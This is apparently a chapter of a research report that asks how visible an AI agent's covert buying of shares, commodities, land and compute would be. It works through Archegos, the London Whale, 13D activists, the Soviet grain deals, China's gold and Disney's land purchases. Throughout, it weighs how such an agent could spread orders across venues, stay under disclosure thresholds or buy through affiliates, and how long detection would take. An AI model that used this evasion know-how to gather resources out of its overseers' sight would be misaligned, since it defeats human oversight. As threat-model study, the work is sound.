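JPMorgan's losses in 2012 show how a dealer market can expose a large trader. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, held a portfolio of credit default swaps in London. These contracts work like insurance on debt, with one side making regular payments and the other paying out if a borrower defaults. The office sold large amounts of this protection on an index of about 120 North American companies. The index dated from 2007 and was thinly traded for a position of that size.

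In the first three months of 2012 the portfolio's net size roughly tripled, from $51 billion to $157 billion, according to a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. These figures are the amount of debt the contracts covered, not money spent. Selling so much protection on the index pushed its price below the combined price of protection on the individual companies. Hedge funds noticed the gap and bought protection on the index. In February the hedge fund manager Boaz Weinstein recommended the trade at an investment conference.

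The mispricing showed that someone was selling heavily, but not who. The seller's name spread because he kept appearing in a market with few dealers. In early April, Bloomberg and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the positions belonged to a JPMorgan trader, Bruno Iksil, whom rivals called the London Whale. His counterparties had identified him without a public record of individual swap trades, which the US did not have at the time.

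The bank's main regulator, by contrast, learned how large the position was only after the press reports, according to the Senate investigators. Even once it was known who held the position, its purpose was disputed. JPMorgan described the portfolio as a hedge against other losses, while the investigators concluded that it had become a risky bet. The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

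This was an extreme case, and it became famous because it went wrong. A position a tenth as large, or one in a busier index, might have attracted no attention. Iksil was also trading after prices had moved against him, which gave rivals a reason to look for him. A buyer who only wanted to hold government bonds would give rivals much less to profit from.

### Do more venues mean more room?

Using an exchange, several dark pools and a few dealers would multiply a buyer's capacity if each venue's price impact were separate from the others'. Under the square-root law, an order for 10,000 shares of the invented company moves the price by 0.2%, and an order for 100,000 shares moves it by 0.63%. If ten venues could each absorb 10,000 shares at the smaller impact, the agent could buy 100,000 shares for a 0.2% rise.

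The mistake is to count the same volume ten times. The 0.2% figure compares 10,000 shares with the whole market's million. If each venue handles a tenth of the trading, 10,000 shares is a tenth of that venue's volume, and the law gives

$$2\%\times\sqrt{\frac{10{,}000}{100{,}000}}\approx 0.63\%$$

So splitting the order evenly would gain nothing even if the venues were completely separate markets.

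Off-exchange prices are also tied to exchange prices. In April 2026, 61% of off-exchange volume traded exactly at the best public bid or ask or at the midpoint between them, according to Rosenblatt. When a share is cheaper on one venue than on another, traders buy it on the first and sell it on the second until the gap closes. A US rule also forbids exchanges from trading at a worse price than another exchange displays. The SEC has proposed abolishing this rule (Basar, 2026, *SEC Urged Not to Degrade NBBO*), and Liquidnet's *Liquidity Landscape* (2026) describes growing worries that this would make the best public price less reliable. Without the rule, small gaps might last longer, but traders would still profit from closing them.

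An agent that buys shares in a dark pool can raise the price on the exchange without sending an order there. The exchange's quotes don't move at first, but the sellers no longer need to sell on the exchange, where their orders would have pushed the price down. The price therefore ends up higher than it would have been. If a wholesaler sells the agent the shares, it may have to buy replacements, which would also push the price up.

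Evidence from real orders supports this. Bucci and colleagues found that impact depends on the net flow of all orders, using data on US institutional orders from 2007 to 2010. Dark pools grew from about 6.5% of US volume in 2008 to 12% in 2011, according to Zhu's figures, so some of those orders almost certainly traded there. Bucci and colleagues did not test whether an order traded entirely in dark pools would have had less impact. Such an order might save the bid-ask spread and avoid alerting fast traders, which could lower its cost somewhat.

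An agent that used only dark pools would also be limited in how much it could buy. If dark pools handle 18% of the invented company's trading, that is 180,000 shares a day. An agent that took a tenth of this would get 18,000 shares a day, worth $900,000, and would need about 111 trading days to acquire 1% of the company.

Splitting orders across venues makes the agent harder to detect for anyone who sees only one venue. A buyer with 1% of trading in a busy stock reached the detection threshold after about two and a half days when background correlation was weak. An observer who saw only a tenth of the trades would need about five weeks. But the public record combines trades from all the venues within seconds, so splitting adds protection only against observers who don't use that record.

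## Hidden stakes in companies: filings and court records

Securities law requires an investor that owns enough of a listed company to disclose its name and the size of its stake. These disclosures can identify a buyer that is anonymous in the trading record.

### Who has to disclose, and when

In the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares must report this to the SEC. An investor who may want to influence the company files the long form, Schedule 13D. The investor must disclose its identity, the source of its money, its reasons for buying the shares and its trades in them over the previous 60 days. The form is due within five business days of crossing 5%, down from ten calendar days before February 2024.

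Investors who don't seek influence can file a shorter form, Schedule 13G, and some of them have much more time to file. A registered fund manager whose stake passes 5% in early January and stays below 10% has until mid-May.

The rule counts beneficial ownership, which means the power to vote shares or to decide when to sell them. Investors who act together must add up their holdings, and this would presumably apply to companies whose accounts were run by copies of one AI system. Schedule 13D is unusual among market records because filers must state their purpose for acquiring the shares, though that purpose is self-reported.

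The 5% line is also high in dollar terms. For the invented company, which is worth $10 billion, it is $500 million. An agent with $2 billion could hold just under $500 million in each of four such companies.

Two other US rules apply above a dollar threshold. Investment managers with at least $100 million in US-listed shares must list their holdings every quarter, and a company that ran the agent's portfolio would probably have to do so. Before a buyer's stake in one company exceeds about $130 million, the buyer must notify that company and the antitrust authorities. Investors who stay at or below 10% and don't intend to influence the company are exempt from this second rule.

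European thresholds start at the same level or lower, and they cover derivatives more fully. The last column of the table concerns contracts that pay out in cash instead of shares.

| Rule | First threshold | Time to report | Do cash-settled derivatives count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Schedule 13D | Over 5% | 5 business days | Generally not |
| EU minimum standard | 5% | 4 trading days | Yes |
| Germany | 3% | 4 trading days | Yes, from 5% |
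| UK, for UK companies | 3% | 2 trading days | Yes |

### The 60 days before a filing

Schedule 13D lists past trades, so researchers can use it to reconstruct purchases that were unannounced at the time. Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2012), in *Do prices reveal the presence of informed trading?*, collected the trades in 1,725 filings from 2001 to 2010 by hand. Most filers were activists, investors who buy a stake to change how a company is run.

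The average filer bought 3.8% of the company in the 60 days before filing and owned 7.7% by the filing date. It traded on only about 15 of those days, but on those days it accounted for around a quarter of the stock's volume.

Filers bought faster after crossing 5% ownership. The average filer traded on 35% of days before crossing and 57% after, and the amount it bought on each of those days rose from 0.3% to 0.8% of the company. The new deadline removes about two trading days between crossing 5% and having to file, in which a filer buying at the average pace would have acquired about 0.9% of the company. A filer could make up some of that by buying faster.

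In 2012, Carl Icahn's fund spent about $775 million on shares of Chesapeake Energy, an oil and gas producer, before disclosing its stake. It bought 49 million shares on 18 trading days, raising its stake from 0.11% to 7.56%. It crossed 5% on May 17 and filed on May 25. Today's rule would have required it to file by May 24.

Prices did respond. The average target's shares beat the market by about 7% in the 60 days before the filing. They beat it by 0.62% on days when the filer bought and lagged it by 0.04% on other days, so the whole gain over the market came on buying days.

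A rise of 7% is close to what the square-root law would predict. A quarter of the volume on 15 days adds up to 3.75 days' volume. If the stock's daily volatility is 3%, which is a guess for companies of this size, the law gives

$$3\%\times\sqrt{3.75}\approx 5.8\%$$

The standard deviation of such a stock's return over 60 days is ordinarily about 23%. A 7% rise is less than a third of that, so it is hard to notice in a single case.

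The shares rose about another 3% in the two days around the filing. If traders had already worked out who was buying and why, the filing should have moved the price very little.

### Why price impact looked lower

Economists often use a stock's measured price impact to gauge informed trading, as Kyle's model suggests. Collin-Dufresne and Fos checked whether such measures would have revealed the filers' trading, and found that the measures indicated less informed trading when the filers were active.

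The best known is Kyle's λ, the price change for a given amount of net buying. It averaged 12.35 on days when filers bought, 27% below its average of 16.85 on other days in the same 60-day window. The price change that remained five minutes after a trade was 19% smaller on buying days. The economist Yakov Amihud's cruder measure, the size of the day's price change divided by dollar volume, was 28% lower on buying days, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between companies.

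Another measure, PIN, estimates what fraction of orders come from informed traders by counting buys and sells:

$$\text{PIN}=\frac{\alpha\mu}{\alpha\mu+2\varepsilon}$$

Here α is the chance that a day has private news, μ is the number of informed orders on such a day, and ε is the number of uninformed orders on each side of the market. If α is 0.4, μ is 50 and ε is 90, PIN is 10%. If the informed traders instead send 75 orders on days when uninformed trading has doubled, PIN falls to 7.7%, even though informed trading is 50% higher. In the real data, PIN was more than 10% lower in the 60 days before a filing than in the same period a year earlier.

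The example also suggests that the gauges failed because filers chose which days to buy. They were more likely to buy when trading was heavy across the whole market, when the market was falling and when the target's own shares were easy to trade. One activist can hardly cause heavy trading across the whole market, so the filers were probably responding to conditions, not creating them. Bradford Cornell and Erik Sirri had suggested in 1992, from a single insider-trading case, that informed buying attracts other traders who wrongly believe they know something too. Collin-Dufresne and Fos think this is at most part of the explanation.

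The version of the study published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2015 adds a second explanation, that activists use limit orders. Observers tend to count these purchases as sales, so the price can rise through the day while the record shows little net buying, which lowers the estimate of λ.

Heavy volume and a price rise with no news to explain it would have been a better warning sign than high price impact, but many stocks have days like that when no activist is buying.

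### Option traders and company insiders

Option prices may faintly reflect the buying. They imply a forecast of how much the share price will move, known as implied volatility. Collin-Dufresne, Fos and Dmitriy Muravyev later found that implied volatility tended to fall on days when activists bought shares in the companies they were targeting. A fall is consistent with option prices reflecting the buying, because a target's share price usually becomes steadier once the activist has disclosed its stake. But the finding is an average over many targets, and implied volatility falls for many other reasons.

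A company's own executives are better placed to detect a hidden buyer. When they see heavy buying and know that the company has no unannounced good news, they can infer that an outsider is behind it. Georgy Chabakauri, Fos and Wei Jiang modelled this advantage and found signs of it in insiders' trades before activists disclosed their stakes. A company's managers might therefore be the first to suspect that an AI agent was building a stake in it.

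### Buyers who are missing from the sample

Every buyer in the 13D study eventually crossed 5% and disclosed, so the sample leaves out buyers who stopped short of 5% and buyers who illegally failed to file. The researchers also excluded cases that involved derivatives. All of these missing groups may include buyers who succeeded in buying quietly. But the sample also leaves out would-be activists who gave up because somebody noticed them and the price rose too much, which makes quiet buying look easier than it was.

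The targets were mostly small as well. A typical stake was worth $30 million, in a company worth $404 million, and the median filer spent $3.3 million in the 60 days. The Icahn purchase shows that much larger sums are possible, but it is one case, and the buyer was exceptionally experienced.

### Archegos

The best-documented hidden position of recent years never appeared in a Schedule 13D. It belonged to Archegos Capital Management, which invested the personal fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang. Most of what follows comes from allegations in the SEC's *Complaint* (2022), but a jury later convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation.

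Archegos relied on total return swaps. Suppose a fund wants to profit from $100 million of a company's shares. It deposits perhaps $20 million with a bank, and the bank promises to pay it any gain on the shares. In return, the fund pays the bank a fee and covers any loss. The bank would owe money if the shares rose, so it hedges by buying $100 million of them. The purchase pushes up the price much as if the fund had bought the shares itself, but the bank is the owner of record.

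According to the SEC, Archegos circulated a daily internal report that compared its shareholdings with the 5% threshold. As it approached 5% of a company, it generally stopped buying shares and entered swaps instead. The SEC alleges that Hwang chose swaps to limit what the market and the banks could see.

At the end of March 2020, Archegos had $1.6 billion of capital, less than the imagined agent's $2 billion. Its gross exposure, the total of its bets on rising and falling prices, was about $10.2 billion. This grew to $54 billion by the start of 2021 and to over $160 billion by March 22, 2021. The growth was self-reinforcing, because rising prices produced gains that Archegos could use as collateral for more swaps.

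By then Archegos's shares and swaps together equalled over 70% of the shares of GSX Techedu, a Chinese tutoring company, and over 50% of those of the media company ViacomCBS. Both percentages rest on Archegos's own estimates of how many shares were available to trade. Its largest position, ViacomCBS, grew as follows. Dividing the position's value by the number of shares gives the approximate share price.

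| Date | Shares held or covered by swaps | Value | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2020 | 49 million | $1.2 billion | $24 |
| October 1, 2020 | 123 million | $3.4 billion | $28 |
| January 1, 2021 | 185 million | $6.7 billion | $36 |
| March 22, 2021 | 286 million | $28.6 billion | $100 |

In the first three months Archegos added 74 million shares, at least 13% of the total by its own estimate, and the price rose by about 15%. The ratio of those two percentages is near the multiplier of one that Gabaix and Koijen estimated for a single company, although share prices were also rising generally. In the last three months Archegos added 101 million shares and the price almost tripled.

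The difference may be partly due to how Archegos traded. Hwang used to have his traders buy discreetly and often go days without adding to a position. In early 2021 their trading frequently exceeded 20% of a stock's daily volume, often reached 30% and sometimes passed 40%. On March 18 it was over half the volume in the fashion retailer Farfetch. The SEC alleges that Hwang had his traders buy before the market opened and in the last half-hour of trading to push prices up. A buyer who wanted to stay hidden would try not to move prices, so the tripling is a poor guide to how much such a buyer would raise them.

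Even so, people couldn't tell from the price who was buying. In June 2020 one of Archegos's own analysts asked Hwang whether a rise in ViacomCBS was a sign of strength. He replied, "No. It is a sign of me buying." A rise could also have other causes. Law360's *USA v. HWANG* records that Archegos's former trader agreed at the trial that Oprah Winfrey's interview with Prince Harry and Meghan Markle had at one point lifted the ViacomCBS price.

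### What each bank knew

About a dozen banks sold swaps to Archegos. Each knew its customer's name and the size of the position it had sold, but had little or no view of Archegos's positions at other banks. When banks asked Archegos about them, it lied. The SEC lists repeated assurances that the largest position was 35% of the firm's capital. On one call, Archegos told a bank the figure was 30% when it was 98%.

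Two banks saw signs of Archegos's hidden position in GSX in public records. Around December 2020, risk staff at one bank noticed that the largest disclosed holders of GSX included several other swap dealers, and asked whether those dealers were hedging swaps with Archegos. In February 2021, an employee at a second bank noticed the same pattern and worried that Archegos might have exposure to almost 20% of the company, when the real figure was about 59%. Archegos's head trader told both banks that other investors must be responsible for those holdings, and the second bank then let Archegos add to its position.

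A cluster of dealer banks among the top holders of a thinly traded stock is a useful clue that somebody has a large swap position, but it doesn't reveal whether the swaps belong to one customer or ten. Someone with the power to question all the banks could have added up the total position, but no bank could make its rivals answer.

### The collapse and the court cases

The public learned of Archegos because it ran out of money. On March 22, 2021, ViacomCBS announced that it would sell $3 billion of new shares, and its share price fell about 10% the next day. Archegos made about $2.6 billion of further trades to support its positions, but its capital still fell from $36.2 billion to $9.2 billion within three days, and it couldn't meet the banks' demands for collateral. The banks then sold the shares they had been holding as hedges. By April 23, ViacomCBS's share price was back below $42.

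Burton, Natarajan and Eom report in *Archegos founder Bill Hwang seeks pardon for fraud that cost banks US$10b* that the banks lost about $10 billion. An agent that bought with its own money would face no demands for collateral, so it would not be exposed in this way, but it couldn't turn $1.6 billion into positions a hundred times larger. A swap also wouldn't give it control of a company, since the customer normally gets no votes.

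In July 2024 a New York jury convicted Hwang on 10 of 11 charges (Sherwood News) and acquitted him of manipulating one of the stocks. That November he was sentenced to 18 years in prison (Neumeister, *Archegos founder Bill Hwang sentenced to 18 years for fraud*, 2024). The firm's chief financial officer got eight years. The former risk director, who had testified for the prosecution, avoided prison. In December 2025 Hwang asked the court to cancel its order that he repay his victims (Law360). Burton and colleagues reported that, as of January 2026, he was free on bail during his appeal and had applied for a presidential pardon.

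The case against Hwang rested on lies to the banks and on manipulated prices. Large swap positions are not illegal in themselves, even when secret. In a separate civil case, investors accused Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs of selling shares on inside knowledge of Archegos's troubles. The appeal judges said that the way Archegos had quietly built its positions might trouble ordinary investors, but noted that the SEC allows such swaps, according to Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Get Receptive Judges in Archegos Appeal* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Prevail in Archegos-Tied Claims Appeal* (2025) reports that the court ruled for the banks in September 2025, partly because Archegos was not an insider of the companies whose shares it had bet on.

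### Porsche and Volkswagen

Thirteen years before Archegos failed, the carmaker Porsche kept the size of its position in Volkswagen secret, even though it had been buying the shares openly since 2005. In March 2008 it dismissed speculation that it was aiming for 75% of the company. On October 26, 2008, it announced that it owned 42.6% of the voting shares and held cash-settled options on another 31.5%, and that it did want 75%. German law at the time did not require investors to disclose such options.

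The German state of Lower Saxony owned about 20% of Volkswagen and wasn't selling. Together with Porsche's 74.1%, that left only about 6% of the shares for everyone else, assuming that the banks on the other side of Porsche's options had bought shares as hedges. But hedge funds had sold short roughly 12%, borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. They now all had to buy at once. The price rose from about €210 on the Friday to over €1,000 on the Tuesday, briefly making Volkswagen the most valuable company in the world.

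Volkswagen's shares had looked expensive for months before Porsche's announcement. Many professional investors concluded that the price was a mistake and bet that it would fall. They also knew that Porsche was buying, but they still badly misjudged the size of its stake. In 2016, a Stuttgart court acquitted Porsche's former chief executive and finance chief of market manipulation.

### Gaps closed and proposals dropped

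European regulators responded by widening the disclosure rules. The UK began to count cash-settled contracts in 2009 and Germany in 2012, and an EU directive of 2013 extended this to all member states. Under these rules, Porsche would have had to disclose its options years before it chose to, and an investor in Archegos's position would have had to report after passing 5% of a European company, or 3% of a UK one.

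The United States has closed less of the gap. Besides shortening the 13D deadline, the SEC clarified in 2023 that filers must describe any cash-settled swaps they hold on the company's shares. This requirement applies only to investors who already have to file for another reason. The SEC had proposed treating some holders of cash-settled derivatives as owners of the underlying shares if they wanted to influence the company. It dropped the proposal and instead issued guidance on when the existing rules might already cover these holders.

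Proposed rule 10B-1 was a more direct remedy. It would have required anyone with a large enough swap position to report it promptly to the SEC. For swaps on shares, the proposed threshold was $300 million or 5% of the class, whichever came first. Archegos's $1.2 billion ViacomCBS position would probably have crossed it by July 2020, when the shares cost about $24. The SEC formally abandoned the rule in June 2025 (*Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions*, 2025) and would need a new proposal to revive it. The SEC's companion rule against fraud and manipulation in swaps, adopted in 2023, remains.

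Since November 2021, US dealers have had to report individual swaps on shares to central databases, including who the customer is. Regulators didn't have these reports when Archegos was growing. The public can see the trades but not the customers' names. An official who sorted the reports by customer could add up a position that a dozen banks each see only in part, if the customer used the same legal identity at every bank.

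## Private purchases of grain, gold and land

A buyer doesn't have to disclose owning 5% of a wheat crop. Buyers of grain, gold and land also often deal privately with each seller, so there may be no public record of their trades. But they still need ships for wheat, vaults for gold and title deeds for land, and any of these might reveal the purchases.

### The Soviet wheat purchases of 1972

In the summer of 1972, the Soviet Union bought more than a quarter of that year's US wheat harvest before the market understood how large the purchases were. Severe weather had ruined much of the Soviet crop. The Soviet trading agency, Exportkhleb, signed fixed-price contracts with six US exporters in July and August. *Exporters' Profits On Sales Of U.S. Wheat To Russia*, an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office, lists the sales.

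| Seller | Million bushels | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Continental Grain | 196.6 | 46% |
| Louis Dreyfus | 82.7 | 19% |
| Cargill | 73.5 | 17% |
| Cook Industries | 33.1 | 8% |
| Bunge | 22.0 | 5% |
| Garnac | 20.2 | 5% |
| Total | 428.1 | 100% |

The wheat cost about $700 million, which is over $5 billion in today's money.

That October, John Fialka, a reporter for the *Washington Star-News*, reconstructed the talks. Two Soviet teams had arrived in Washington at the end of June. One negotiated credit for grain purchases with US officials, while the other phoned four large grain companies from a hotel suite and met each one separately. Cargill's chief trader recalled that when he brought up wheat, the Soviets changed the subject back to corn. On July 8 President Nixon announced the credit agreement, worth up to $750 million over three years. The agreement suggested large purchases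 spread over those three years, but the wheat contracts alone came to nearly $750 million within two months.

The Soviet need for wheat was publicly known. CIA's *Washington Star Articles, 'Big Soviet Wheat Deal,' Parts 1 and 2* (1972), a memo that checked Fialka's reporting, cites an unclassified US report from Moscow, dated June 26, that the Soviets had lost a third of their winter grain and might buy more wheat later in the year. An attentive reader could therefore have known who was likely to buy, and why, before Exportkhleb signed the first contract, but outsiders did not know the total amount.

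The sellers seem to have lacked it too. Five of the six let GAO examine their records. On July 4, the day before the first sale, these five had together sold 6.5 million bushels more hard winter wheat (the main type in the deal) than they had bought. A company that expected a huge order would have stocked up first. Their results on the Soviet sales ranged from a profit of 2 cents a bushel to a loss of 1.9 cents. GAO concluded that the exporters either had no inside information about Soviet plans or didn't use it. The evidence doesn't cover Louis Dreyfus, which refused access, and GAO had to rely on the other companies' own statements about their foreign affiliates.

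The story broke in August, after a trade publication received several calls from a man who gave his name as John Smith and claimed to belong to a British intelligence unit. Fialka could not establish who he was. Even at the end of October, the CIA memo described the newspaper's breakdown of sales by company as the most complete so far. The agency's estimate of the total was slightly lower because it knew less about the smaller sellers.

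### The price rose after the deal

A buyer of shares pays for its own price impact, but the Soviets avoided much of theirs. The exporters promised them wheat they didn't yet own, at a fixed price of about $1.61 a bushel. Much of the impact came later, when the exporters had to buy that wheat.

The government also absorbed some of the impact. For years it had paid exporters a subsidy to cover the gap between the US price of wheat and a lower target price for exports. GAO's daily figures for hard winter wheat show the two prices diverging.

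| Date in 1972 | US price at the port | Subsidy | Net export price |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 3 | $1.68 | $0.05 | $1.63 |
| July 31 | $1.80 | $0.16 | $1.64 |
| August 7 | $2.05 | $0.31 | $1.74 |
| August 24 | $2.12 | $0.38 | $1.74 |
| September 25 | $2.40 | none | $2.40 |

The US price rose only 7% in July, but it was up 26% by late August and 42% by late September. Officials had assured exporters that the subsidy would keep pace with the US price, and until August it mostly did, so exporters could more safely sell wheat cheaply before buying it. If the officials had known the total, they might have ended the promise sooner. Subsidy payments for the budget year were planned at $67 million but reached $316 million, about half of which went to sales to other countries.

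Traders expected Soviet buying to raise wheat prices, but they greatly underestimated how much. *The Russian Wheat Deal* (Luttrell, 1973) reports that on August 15, 1972, wheat futures for delivery the following May cost $1.85 a bushel, only a few cents above the price at the time. In May, the price was $2.71.

By August 1973 farmers were getting $4.45 a bushel, almost three times the $1.51 of a year earlier. Newspapers blamed the Soviet deal. Luttrell, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, pointed to other causes, including bad harvests elsewhere, a collapse in Peru's output of fish meal (an animal feed), currency changes that made US crops cheaper abroad, and rapid growth in the US money supply.

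The timing supports Luttrell. In mid-July 1973, a year after the first Soviet contract, wheat futures for September delivery still averaged $2.56. According to a later GAO letter, they began climbing steadily on July 18, the day the government lifted its ceiling on food prices. Officials also blamed poor foreign crops and unusually heavy early buying. The tripling is therefore a poor measure of the Soviet purchases' impact. The 42% rise by late September 1972 is a better one, but it also reflects purchases by other countries that saw the Soviets buying and wanted to secure their own supplies.

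### Reports that went to the wrong office

The Commodity Exchange Authority, the part of the Agriculture Department that policed futures markets, was already collecting figures that might have revealed the total. Companies with large positions in grain futures had to report them to the agency. The grain merchants among them also had to file a weekly statement of the grain they owned and the amounts they had agreed to buy or sell at fixed prices. The Soviet contracts were fixed-price sales, so they belonged in these statements.

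The officials who ran the wheat subsidy worked in the same department but did not receive the reports. An assistant secretary told GAO that he had only recently learned the reports were available. He began getting them around July 1973, a year after they would have been useful.

GAO concluded that the reports would have alerted officials sooner if the department had enforced the filing rules and compared the figures. The assistant secretary and the head of the Authority thought the reports were not very relevant to subsidy decisions, since they didn't separate exports from domestic sales. GAO accepted that a weekly report could come too late when events moved so fast. Still, several large exporters had promised far more wheat than usual within a few weeks of a Soviet delegation's visit. Someone who added up the amounts they reported could have guessed the buyer without seeing its name on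 the forms.

### New reporting duties and a repeat in 1977

Congress responded in August 1973 with a law that made exporters report their foreign sales to the Agriculture Department every week, starting that October. According to the USDA Foreign Agricultural Service, exporters must now report large sales by 3 p.m. on the next business day. This rule applies when an exporter sells at least 100,000 tonnes of a covered commodity to one destination in a day, or at least 200,000 tonnes in a week. The thresholds for soybean oil are lower. An agent that spent $2 billion on wheat for export at $250 a tonne would buy 8 million tonnes, or eighty times the daily threshold.

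These reports show how much was sold more reliably than who bought it. The USDA Foreign Agricultural Service's *Export Sales to China and Mexico* (November 2, 2026) announced the sale of 1.73 million tonnes of corn to Mexico without naming the buyer. Five days earlier, the agency's *Export Sales to Unknown Destinations* had announced the sale of 120,000 tonnes of soybeans without naming even the country. The reports can also be incomplete. USA Rice's *USDA to Step Up Enforcement of Export Sales Reporting* (2018) says that reported rice sales in early 2018 came to only about 83% of the rice exports counted by the Census Bureau, and 43% for exports to the UK. Knowingly failing to report can bring a fine of up to $25,000 and a year in prison. The rules cover only exports, so they would miss a buyer who stored the grain in the United States.

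The Federation of American Scientists (1973) warned a month after reporting began that no such system could be precise while exporters were free to sell to their own overseas subsidiaries. In 1975 the Soviets again bought large amounts without announcing it first, and Washington suspended further sales until Moscow signed a long-term agreement. Under its terms, given in GAO's *Long-Term Bilateral Grain Agreements With the Soviet Union and China* (1989), the Soviets had to buy at least 6 million tonnes of US wheat and corn a year and consult the US government before buying more than 8 million.

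The Soviets got around this in 1977. From mid-July, agents acting for Moscow bought through European subsidiaries of US grain dealers and through European firms with American offices, according to Time's *Another Soviet Grain Sting*. Under the letter of the agreement, these purchases did not count towards the 8 million tonnes. US intelligence expected a Soviet harvest of 215 million tonnes, which would have left little need for imports. That November, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev announced a harvest of only 194 million. By then the Soviets had secretly contracted for 18 to 20 million tonnes from the US, Canada, Australia and India.

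There had been clues. Time reported that Chicago traders had heard of big Soviet purchases eight weeks earlier. Soviet front companies in Paris had chartered so many grain ships that world freight rates rose 15%, and US wheat and corn prices edged up at harvest time, when they usually fall. These clues are easier to recognize in hindsight, since freight rates and grain prices also rise for other reasons. Time estimated that secrecy had saved the Soviets up to $100 million.

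GAO's *Agricultural Export Reporting Issues* (1978) judged that the reporting system had not worked as an early warning. An official committee, quoted in GAO (1979), later found that when a foreign firm sold US grain, the sale entered the reports only once that firm bought the grain from a US company. Until then, most of the market might not know about the sale. The committee wanted the power to make foreign firms report when supplies were tight. But the department's lawyers said it could not punish a US company for failing to report a foreign affiliate's contracts if the company did not know about them.

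### Gold that central banks don't report

Central banks can hide gold purchases for much longer than grain buyers can hide theirs. In April 2009 China announced that its official holdings had grown from 600 to 1,054 tonnes since 2003. It said it had bought the gold at home, partly by refining scrap, so import records would not have shown it. It then reported no change until July 2015, when it announced that it held 1,658 tonnes.

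The extra 604 tonnes were worth roughly $25 billion at the average price of those years. Spread evenly, that is about $16 million per trading day, in a market that trades well over $100 billion a day. If the square-root law holds for gold, a buyer with such a small share of trading shifts the price by only about a hundredth of one standard deviation, which is too little for anyone to detect the buyer from the price.

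Analysts instead try to estimate such buying by adding up a country's mine production and imports, subtracting what jewellers, industry and private investors appear to have bought, and attributing some of the remainder to the central bank. Any error in these figures carries over into the estimate. In April 2015 Bloomberg Intelligence used trade and production data to estimate that China might hold 3,510 tonnes. Three months later China announced holdings of less than half that. The estimate implied that China had added four times as much gold since 2009 as it reported. Either the estimate was far too high or China left some gold out of its announcement, and outsiders still can't tell which.

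More recent estimates are just as far apart. Metals Focus, a consultancy that supplies figures to the World Gold Council, estimates central banks' purchases from published reserves, trade data and confidential information. By late 2025 its figures implied that central banks were publicly reporting only about a third of their purchases, down from about nine-tenths four years earlier. China was then reporting purchases of one or two tonnes a month, but analysts at Société Générale thought, based on trade data, that it might buy as much as 250 tonnes that year. Bruce Ikemizu, the head of Japan's bullion market association, put China's total holdings near 5,000 tonnes, about twice the official figure.

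A private buyer would have no reserves to publish, though a bullion dealer would normally check its identity. At $4,000 an ounce, $2 billion buys about 15.5 tonnes of gold, far less than the amount in dispute over China's gold alone.

### Buying land parcel by parcel

Land is harder to buy quietly. Each parcel has its own owner, and an owner who learns that a rich buyer needs their parcel can hold out for a much higher price. The buyer can't wait for another seller to offer the same thing, as it could with shares.

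In 1964 and 1965 Walt Disney's company bought about 27,000 acres near Orlando, Florida, for roughly $5 million, or about $180 an acre. It bought through several companies whose names had no obvious link to Disney. Its agents first took options on the largest tracts, which gave it the right to buy them later at an agreed price. When the companies recorded their first big deeds in May 1965, the *Orlando Sentinel* began reporting on a mystery buyer, and people speculated that it was an aircraft or car maker.

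That October Emily Bavar, an editor at the paper, asked Walt Disney in California whether he was the buyer. He denied it, but he knew so much about central Florida that she became suspicious. The *Sentinel* named Disney within days, and Florida's governor confirmed it. The scale of the purchase had been visible for five months before anyone could prove who was behind it, and by then Disney had most of the land it needed.

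Flannery Associates kept its backers hidden for longer. From 2018 it spent more than $800 million on over 50,000 acres of Solano County, between San Francisco and Sacramento. Local people could see the company's name on the deeds, but not who was paying. Because much of the land lay around Travis Air Force Base, members of Congress worried that the money was foreign, and federal officials investigated for months without identifying the investors.

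Flannery had offered well above the usual price for farmland. In May 2023 it sued a group of landowners for $510 million, accusing them of conspiring to push prices even higher, and the court papers showed how much it had already spent. That August *The New York Times* reported that the backers were Silicon Valley investors, including Michael Moritz, Reid Hoffman and Laurene Powell Jobs, who wanted to build a city. An agent with $2 billion could have paid for the whole purchase with less than half its money, but it would have needed people to negotiate with the owners and sign for the land.

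### What exposed each buyer

| Buyer | Amount | Time before exposure | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1972 | 428 million bushels of wheat | Over a month | Trade press, as prices rose |
| Soviet Union, 1977 | 18–20 million tonnes of grain | Over three months | Brezhnev's harvest figure |
| China, 2009–2015 | 604 tonnes of gold | Six years | Its own announcement |
| Disney, 1964–1965 | 27,000 acres | Over a year | Deeds, then a journalist |
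| Flannery, 2018–2023 | Over 50,000 acres | Five years | Deeds and a lawsuit, then journalists |

Price movements alone did not expose any of these buyers. The closest case was in 1972, when wheat prices rose 13% between August 2 and August 7, around the time news of the purchases was getting out.

Physical delivery did not reliably expose the buyer. Freight rates rose in 1977 without alerting US officials. After the US restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980, GAO's *Monitoring Difficult Shortfall Substantially Offset* found that officials could not feasibly track grain rerouted through northern European ports. One load of grain can replace another, so a shipment's papers don't prove who finally receives the grain.

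Paperwork was most useful for detecting land purchases, because a buyer normally records a deed to protect its ownership. Deeds showed how much land somebody had bought, and journalists identified the buyer. In the 1972 wheat deal, each seller knew its customer, but nobody had added up the sales.

### Purchases that nobody discovered

Like the sample of 13D filers, this list leaves out buyers who stayed hidden and buyers who gave up. Outsiders could still be guessing about China's purchases if China had not disclosed them, and other buyers may never have disclosed theirs.

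These five cases can show that purchases on this scale are possible, but not how often they succeed. Nobody has counted the failed attempts, which seldom make the news, such as a developer giving up after a landowner guesses the plan or a grain buyer driving up the price with the first phone call.

Purchases that hurt somebody are also more likely to be recorded. In its 1989 review, GAO wrote that the Soviets made no "large, unexpected, disruptive purchases" during the seven years of the first grain agreement. The Soviets did buy secretly in 1977, one of those years, but harvests were so large that the buying did little harm, which may be why GAO didn't count it.

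## How visible purchases of computing power are

An AI agent can't run on wheat or gold. It runs on computing power, often called compute, and with more of it the agent could run more copies of itself, spend longer on a problem or train a successor. People who worry about AI systems gathering resources therefore discuss compute more than anything else. Proposed international agreements to prevent dangerous AI also rely largely on controlling the chips that supply it, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that runs most AI systems.)

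### Chips, contracts and hourly rental

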